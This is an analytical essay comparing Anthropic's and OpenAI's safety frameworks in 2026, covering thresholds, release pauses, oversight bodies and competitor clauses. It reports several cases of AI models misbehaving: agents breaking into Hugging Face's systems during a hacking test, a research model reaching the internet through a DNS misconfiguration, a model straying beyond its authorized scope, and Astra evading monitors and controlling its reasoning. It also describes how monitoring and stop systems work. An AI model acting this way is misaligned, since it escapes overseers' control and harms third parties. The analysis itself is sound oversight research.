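The unredacted report was less definite than Anthropic's public statement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the unredacted report. In the policy's example, that factor corresponds to a 76-fold scale-up, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. Anthropic's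 public statement matched its best guess but hid how close the estimate was to the threshold, which readers would most have wanted to know.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already met the threshold by 15 July. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which treated doubtful cases as dangerous by default, an estimate of 1.97 would probably have counted as crossing the threshold. Version 3.4 has no such default, so Anthropic could treat the threshold as unmet if it had probably not been crossed.

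METR published this review on 5 November together with a broader study, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results. Since October 2025, scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. METR counted three unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October.

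Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These self-reports come partly from informal Slack polls, so the figure may be much too high. But the gap between 12 and 1.9 illustrates why Anthropic didn't define its threshold in terms of productivity.

METR's overall best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast and says METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

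The policy's threshold is a doubling of the pace expected without AI, so a company that has doubled its old pace may not have met it. If the 80% is a share of the extra pace, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Its actual pace, twice the old one, was only about 1.7 times that. On this reading, Anthropic hadn't met the threshold in October and would have needed a pace of 2.4 times the old one. This is a rough calculation, and METR's range is wide enough to allow either answer. The April wording already included the same comparison, so if these numbers are about right, the July revision probably made little difference.

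Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same evidence differently. She concluded from her colleagues' study and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes how quickly the estimates rose. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on tests and risks that it published with the model.

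Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but thought it was the right decision, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Publishing methods for speeding up AI research would be dangerous, but it would also help competitors, so a company that cared only about its profits would have made the same redactions.

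### The determination

Anthropic changed its public position several times in less than three weeks. Zinner compared the three versions of the company's stock-market filing, and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is part of the same series of statements.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
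| 2 November | First amendment | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model hasn't met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible. The system card covers a single model, which Anthropic also said did not seem close to replacing its researchers. The amendment covers the company's direction, and Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Anthropic also removed a sentence saying it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

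Acting on expectations is the more cautious choice. Benchmarks lag behind research, so a company that waits for a clear trend in its scores will respond to an acceleration that began months earlier. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's study. Its policy therefore let it declare the threshold met early but would also have let it wait, and outsiders would have had little evidence to challenge either decision.

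Anthropic made the announcement in a prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful there than in a Risk Report. However, a company that is unsure whether it has met a threshold is safer telling investors that it has, so the filing may reflect the caution of Anthropic's lawyers as much as the beliefs of its researchers.

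### What follows from meeting it

Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy attaches the following plans and duties to the threshold.

| Subject | What Anthropic says it will do | What it leaves to judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Complete ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers | Which projects, and whether they have succeeded |
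| Monitoring | Log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and models | Which work is critical |
| Alignment | Test Claude's behavior systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings | Which results would be bad enough to stop |
| Jailbreaks | Improve its own testing until it finds them better than bug bounty participants do | How to make the comparison |
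| Disclosure | Report progress on all of the above, with at least one outside reviewer | What to redact from the public version |
| Delay | Hold back in two situations that depend on rivals | Whether it is in one of them |

Some of this work is under way. Business Today, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

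Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold are far more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models, not even a malicious employee with the highest level of access or a team backed by a leading state. Anthropic expects that guarding against such employees will require controls on the chief executive too. Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to follow these recommendations.

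Outside review is compulsory only for reports that cover a model that has crossed this threshold, but Anthropic has said that the company met the threshold and Mythos 5.2 didn't. If no particular model has crossed it, the requirement may not apply yet. This might not matter much in practice, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review and Anthropic has promised one as part of its plan for the threshold. But the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to resolve the ambiguity.

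The commitments about rivals cover models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so Anthropic's expectation of building one soon could trigger them. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay until it has a strong safety argument. If all competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them. Both conditions are hard for one company to establish.

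### The release pause

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Releases will resume when the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). The pause is separate from the six-week delay in training the next model, though some headlines treated them as one. The pause concerns misuse of existing models, while the delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the next model's security and alignment.

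The pause covers only new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell when the pause began. Anthropic gave no end date for the pause and could also extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic had a reason to distrust its systems for catching misuse. In August it disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been missing from some uses of its models for eleven months, including 133 million chats with contractors, according to a headline in The Next Web. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so its leaders had believed the safeguard was working. There is no evidence that this episode led to the pause, but it makes the stated reason more credible.

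*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are to follow, including several senior leaders. Moving that many people is harder to fake than a change of schedule, because employees would notice if it hadn't happened. The company is also setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

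The policy doesn't appear to have required any of this. Meeting the threshold for automated research creates no duty to stop releasing models, and Anthropic's commitment to delay applies when it is far ahead, which by Amodei's account it wasn't. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

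Anthropic's promise to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before comes closest to an obligation. Anthropic would have had to hold back a new model if it couldn't keep that promise, but it hasn't said that this was the problem. The available evidence suggests that the company's leaders chose to pause, and they presented their steps as a voluntary start on the legislation Amodei wants.

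The order of events supports this for the training delay. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's original filing on 26 October mentioned a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. METR had not yet published its reviews and Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold met, so neither public event can have caused the decision.

### What unforced caution reveals

In the standard model, an outsider mostly can't infer that leaders have a small bias from the fact that they hold back voluntarily. Leaders choose a level of access θ + b, where θ is the best level for the public and b is their bias. An outsider who sees only this choice can't tell whether it is low because the bias is small or because the AI model is dangerous.

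Suppose an outsider thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3, and that every value of θ is equally likely. Leadership is free to choose and picks access of 0.4. Then θ must be 0.35 if the bias is 0.05, or 0.1 if the bias is 0.3. These values of θ are equally likely, so the choice doesn't change the outsider's odds on the bias. Only a choice below 0.3 would rule out the larger bias, because a leader with that bias would allow access of 0.3 even for a model the public would lock away.

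Full release is more informative. A leader with a bias of 0.05 wants full release only when θ is at least 0.95, which happens 5% of the time, while a leader with a bias of 0.3 wants it 30% of the time. After one full release, the outsider should put the chance that the leader has the larger bias at about 86%.

Restraint is stronger evidence about leaders' bias if the bias is proportional, meaning that leaders want some multiple of the access the public wants. A leader who wants 1.5 times as much stops short of full release two-thirds of the time, and one who wants three times as much does so only one-third of the time. If the two biases seemed equally likely beforehand, any choice short of full release makes the smaller one twice as likely as the larger. Several such choices would be stronger evidence if the models were unrelated, but successive Claude models are too similar for that.

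These calculations are inferences from the model, and they assume that leaders simply choose what they prefer. Leaders may also hold back to look cautious. Choosing the public's preferred level instead of their own lowers their payoff by b², which is 0.0025 for the smaller bias and 0.09 for the larger. If a reputation for caution adds 0.05 to their payoff, only the leader with the smaller bias will hold back, so restraint reveals the bias. If it adds 0.2, both will hold back, and restraint reveals nothing about their bias.

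In November 2026, a reputation for caution was probably very valuable to Anthropic. It had listed its shares eleven days before the announcement and was asking Congress for new laws. According to Nolan, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Leaders with either level of bias would have had good reason to announce a pause.

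The pause also may not have cost shareholders much. At the earlier rough estimate of $0.8 billion for a month's delay, six weeks would cost about $1.2 billion in revenue. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of roughly $90 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the pause. Still, investors don't seem to have seen the pause as a serious loss. The price could fall if rivals pull ahead during a longer one.

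The delay for better security is weak evidence of how leaders weigh public harm against profit, because model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets and even a company that cared nothing for the public would want to protect them from theft. The pause for better misuse detection is somewhat stronger evidence, because most of the people misuse would hurt aren't customers or shareholders.

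The best evidence in the leaders' favor comes from decisions that brought them little publicity. Anthropic first disclosed the training delay to investors as a risk, which was unlikely to win much praise. Earlier in the year it held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Tech Trenches takes the contrast as a sign that the November announcement was mostly for show. But a four-month delay that Amodei defended only months later is hard to explain as publicity, and it set Anthropic back more than a six-week delay would.

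An outsider could learn more about the bias from independent evidence of how dangerous the models are. If METR had told the outsider in the example that θ was about 0.35, the outsider could have inferred from access of 0.4 that the bias was about 0.05. METR did find that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models Anthropic had in July, but that finding doesn't cover misuse or the newer models that the pause affects. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not yet giving evaluators all the access they promised.

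Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. The promise also leaves the decision with the leaders whose bias is in question, as does the November pause, which ends when Anthropic is satisfied. Leaders could give stronger evidence that their bias is small by letting someone else, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, decide when the pause ends. If the Trust would choose roughly what the public wants, then the more biased the leaders are, the more they would give up by agreeing.

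## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra models

OpenAI's framework contains a blunter rule than any in Anthropic's current policy. If a model reaches the highest level of danger, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later.

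### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| Category | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
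| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

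Cutting the time to a fifth means progressing five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of pace. The baselines differ, but a company could double its pace and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It keeps a research list, without thresholds, for dangers that don't yet meet these conditions, including nuclear weapons and models that deliberately do badly on tests.

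The requirements for High models differ by category. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs the usual safeguards before release, and safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. For a model that is High in self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls.

OpenAI does not quantify what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. To show that it has guarded against misuse, it can argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring catches attackers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For the risk that a model does harm on its own, it can argue that the model follows instructions faithfully or that oversight would stop it, among other things. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI for not saying how confident it must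 be in these arguments and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

For Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule looks firmer, but in April 2025 OpenAI had not written that standard, and it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Anthropic's early policy had the same gap, since the company never fully defined ASL-4.

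### Who can stop a release

For each release, the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

OpenAI states in the framework that leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes its final decisions. A member who kept recommending delays might reasonably worry about not being reappointed.

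The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But a release goes ahead unless directors step in, whereas Anthropic's board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports in advance.

The standard model suggests how far the threat of reversal deters leadership. Suppose the board reverses a departure from a cap with probability p. A reversal puts access back at the cap, c, and costs leadership a further E in embarrassment. Complying costs leadership (θ + b − c)², and departing costs it p × [(θ + b − c)² + E] on average. So leadership departs when

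(θ + b − c)² > pE/(1 − p).

The threat of reversal therefore works like a departure cost K of pE/(1 − p). For b = 0.2, K must be at least 0.16 for every departure to help the public. That requires an E of at least 0.16 if the board reverses half of all departures, and at least 0.48 if it reverses a quarter. If a reversal causes no embarrassment, leadership loses nothing by trying, although the board still undoes some of the damage. The framework doesn't require the board to publish a reversal, so E may be small. This is an inference from the model, not a finding about OpenAI's board.

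OpenAI uses the same procedure to change the framework itself. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. OpenAI's chief executive can amend the Preparedness Framework unless the board intervenes, whereas Anthropic needs its board's approval to amend its policy.

Outsiders can't see how these arrangements worked for Astra. In its posts about the model on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board, and uses only "we" for whoever reached a conclusion or paused something.

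### The text in force

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the current version in April 2025. In May 2026, it added a separate document on its compliance with Californian and European rules, in which it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this a rewrite and reports that OpenAI believes the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. On 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

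OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of the framework by the end of November, so the April 2025 text still applies. OpenAI cited that text when it designated Astra, but many of the safeguards it now relies on appear only in blog posts and in the documents it published with the model.

### The July breach

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

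Under the framework, OpenAI tests a model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and then adds safeguards. This sequence fits the July event badly because the test itself caused the damage. OpenAI can apply the framework earlier in development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but a company that underestimates a model won't make that forecast. Running a model with tools during a test already delegates some access to it, so the cap took effect too late.

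OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

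The framework didn't require the pause; OpenAI's leaders chose it. When OpenAI finds evidence that a safeguard isn't working, it must check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient, but it may keep training in the meantime. The leaders' choice is only weak evidence about their bias, since almost any company would want to stop its software from breaking into other companies' systems, if only to avoid being sued.

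### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. Eleven days later, a significant number of research jobs were still on hold.

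OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence behind the designation on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by human experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

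The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert work OpenAI describes covers one browser and one operating system. Either OpenAI has more evidence than it published, or it still had some doubt and chose the stricter label.

OpenAI also decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Without help from other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into assisting a cyberattack, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and account checks to catch the roughly one in twelve attempts that Astra doesn't refuse. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

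This is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which it amended six days after the release, that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI was therefore relying more on monitoring while monitoring was becoming less reliable.

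The public version refuses advanced cyber work. OpenAI first gave those abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access program for defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the restriction would also prevent some legitimate security work. In delegation terms, OpenAI gave broad access to most of the model's abilities and limited access to the most dangerous ones, which is better than setting one level for everything if the separation holds.

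On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialized model also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that OpenAI planned to offer it to all approved customers of another program, Daybreak Red, within weeks. The main protection is vetting, which the framework accepts as a safeguard, but its appendix gives examples of adequate vetting only for High models. OpenAI hasn't published a standard for whom to trust with a Critical model.

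### A second escape and a withheld model

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet by exploiting a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

If the model was in Astra's class, the framework required safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk during development. Those safeguards had just failed, so the rule arguably required OpenAI to stop that training run, but nothing required it to stop the others. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

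OpenAI also held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, the next version. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its scope. The framework forbids releasing such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, including the risk that the model acts on its own. OpenAI cites "our safety standards" as its reason and doesn't name a clause, but the decision fits the written rule better than any of the pauses do. It is also the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a planned release. OpenAI probably lost little, because customers could still buy the first Astra.

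OpenAI then began to require safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says developers "should" have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". By 9 November, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, every research job in which a model works as an agent had to have a link to an approved safety case.

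A system called Control Room enforces this. Each job needs an identification number, and the computers running the model check with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. If staff or monitoring systems withdraw permission, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every job stops. Researchers can't easily talk their way past this limit, but the people who approve the safety cases and run the system still answer to leadership.

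On 18 November, OpenAI described how these reviews fit together from training to public release, and wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations. Under the April 2025 text, the group reviews every release the framework covers. The new wording may be looser, or it may only reflect that OpenAI now makes many more determinations, including some early in research.

The last two columns of this table are an interpretation.

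| Step in 2026 | What the April 2025 framework required | What leaders chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-week training pause after the July breach | A review of the safeguards that had failed | To stop training during the review |
| Stricter controls on Astra from 7 August | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical | To act on doubt alone, and to pause only the work that fell short |
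| Limited release on 3 September | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Which safeguards to use, and whether they were sufficient |
| 11-day halt from 20 September | Adequate safeguards during development, if the model was Critical | To stop all training of the most capable models |
| Holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra | No release without sufficient safeguards | To judge that the model wasn't ready |
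| Safety cases | Nothing | The whole requirement |

### When doubt counts as danger

Unlike version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework has no rule that treats a model as dangerous when its capabilities are in doubt. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it requires extra protection for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. On 7 August it applied a lower bar, "cannot rule out", and so was stricter than its framework requires.

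The standard model shows when this kind of caution is worthwhile. In the earlier example, leaders have a bias of 0.2, and access is capped at 0.3 for models that the test classes as dangerous and at 0.8 for the rest. Suppose the test can't classify models with θ between 0.4 and 0.6. If the company treats them as safe, leaders choose θ + 0.2 and the public loses 0.040 on average. If it treats them as dangerous, access is 0.3 and the average loss is 0.043. So caution makes almost no difference when too little access is as bad as too much. When too much access is four times as bad, the average loss is 0.16 if the company treats these models as safe and still 0.043 if it treats them as dangerous. The second case seems more realistic for a model that might be able to break into critical systems.

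However, treating doubt as danger narrows the options delegated to leaders only if they are required to do it. If they can apply the presumption to one model and ignore it for the next, they can still choose between the strict limit and the loose one. OpenAI did make it harder to change its mind about Astra, because after 7 August it would have had to explain publicly why the model was safe after all. Adding a sentence to the framework that requires the presumption would make it harder to abandon for any model.

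OpenAI's monitoring procedure already includes a similar presumption. When a high-priority alert arrives, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company could apply the same rule to thresholds.

OpenAI's leaders may also have had little reason to avoid the Critical label. The company released Astra 27 days after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating, and it chose the safeguards itself. A Critical rating in cybersecurity can even help sell a model, since security firms want one that finds flaws other tools miss. Biology would be a better test of OpenAI's honesty about thresholds, because a company can't easily sell the ability to design a new pathogen, and a Critical rating there might keep a finished model off the market for months.

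### Writing the limit at the last moment

The rule to halt development lasts only until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard, so OpenAI can end a halt by writing one. It hasn't published anything called a Critical standard. On a generous reading, its August and September posts are the standard, because they describe the controls it now requires for Astra. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra altogether until it had published a proper standard. Instead, it continued smaller-scale training and restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI hasn't said which reading it adopted.

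There is a good argument for writing the standard late. A version written in April 2025 would probably have relied heavily on sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software), and OpenAI says the July breach showed that sandboxes alone aren't enough. Leaders also knew far more about Astra in August 2026 than anyone could have known about a hypothetical model 16 months earlier.

However, leaders who write a limit for a nearly finished model also have nearly full discretion. Suppose the public could have set a cap for dangerous models in advance. The best cap for leaders with a bias of b is b below the top of the dangerous range. Leaders who later choose freely do better for the public than this cap only if their bias has fallen below b/2. For b = 0.2, the cap is 0.3, and a bias of 0.1 gives the same expected loss of 0.01 with or without it. The bias could halve in the weeks after a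 public scandal, when a second accident would do great harm to the company. But there won't always be a recent scandal when a model reaches a new level.

This calculation, also inferred from the model, assumes that whoever set the cap in advance knew how dangerous the models would be. If they could easily have set it wrongly, waiting looks better. One compromise would be to fix in advance who must approve a Critical standard and how long it must be public before anyone relies on it, and leave the technical content until later. OpenAI's framework specified neither who must approve the standard nor how long it must be public.

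So far, nearly all of OpenAI's changes in practice have made it stricter. It monitors more, tests more and asks for more evidence than the April 2025 framework requires. But because these practices aren't in the framework, OpenAI can drop them without amending it, and outsiders might not notice. Publishing the promised rewrite would turn at least some of them into limits on its leaders' discretion. The rewrite could also remove the rule to halt development, the part of the April 2025 text that OpenAI would find most inconvenient at the next Critical model.

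### The framework against the five tests

The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model with ordinary protection, and the company seems to have wanted to release GPT‑6.1 Astra until the tests went badly. The limit is vague, however, because leaders decide what "sufficiently" means.

On paper, the limits also tighten as models become more dangerous, since a Critical model needs safeguards even if OpenAI never plans to release it. That would be appropriate for a company whose leaders expect to bear little of the harm from a catastrophe, because the bias may be largest for the most dangerous models. A separate clause loosens the limits by letting OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

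The framework's weakest part is that leadership appoints the group that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even the staff who supply the evidence may have lost some independence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, but the framework wouldn't have prevented a reorganization, because it makes leadership responsible for resourcing the work and sets no minimum.

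Outside evaluators could compensate for this. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI brings them in only when it thinks a release warrants it. In November it signed agreements with four organizations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The agreements give outsiders much better access than before, but there is no sign that any of the four can stop a run or a release.

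The framework's procedures make it easy for leaders to depart from a limit. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on an override, a reclassification or a rewrite, and the board acts only afterwards. Most of what discourages departures therefore comes from outside the framework. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the state wins, leaders will have a stronger reason to keep to their safeguards than the framework gives them.

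Because OpenAI's leaders can rewrite the framework, its next version depends largely on what Altman and his colleagues want. According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal at the end of November for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level, and the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. This is a sensible place to start because Astra is becoming harder to monitor. To set the levels, OpenAI favors combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests.

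Perplexity would be harder to dispute than "many hardened systems" because it is a number. But Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code that nobody outside can check, so for now outsiders would still have to rely on the company's own reporting.

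## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI's shared limits would apply to every developer, but they are still only a proposal. For now, a company that accepts a strict limit risks falling behind rivals that don't. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded with competitor clauses, which make a developer's own limits depend on what its rivals do.

### What the clauses say

Anthropic's first clause about competitors was a footnote in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US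 government to regulate. The footnote was part of the rule on amending the policy, so the board would have had to approve the change, and Anthropic would have had to publish it before it took effect. Anthropic didn't say how low the safeguards could go, how it would establish what the competitor had done, or whether it would ever raise them again.

OpenAI attaches more conditions to its clause, which has been in force since April 2025. The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards for that kind of ability, but only if it

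- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a dangerous system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, which would be much harder for outsiders to check.

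OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how rivals protect their dangerous models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that a rival's weak safeguards affected this judgment or show that its own are stronger, so this route would be easier for leaders who wanted to rely on a rival's carelessness.

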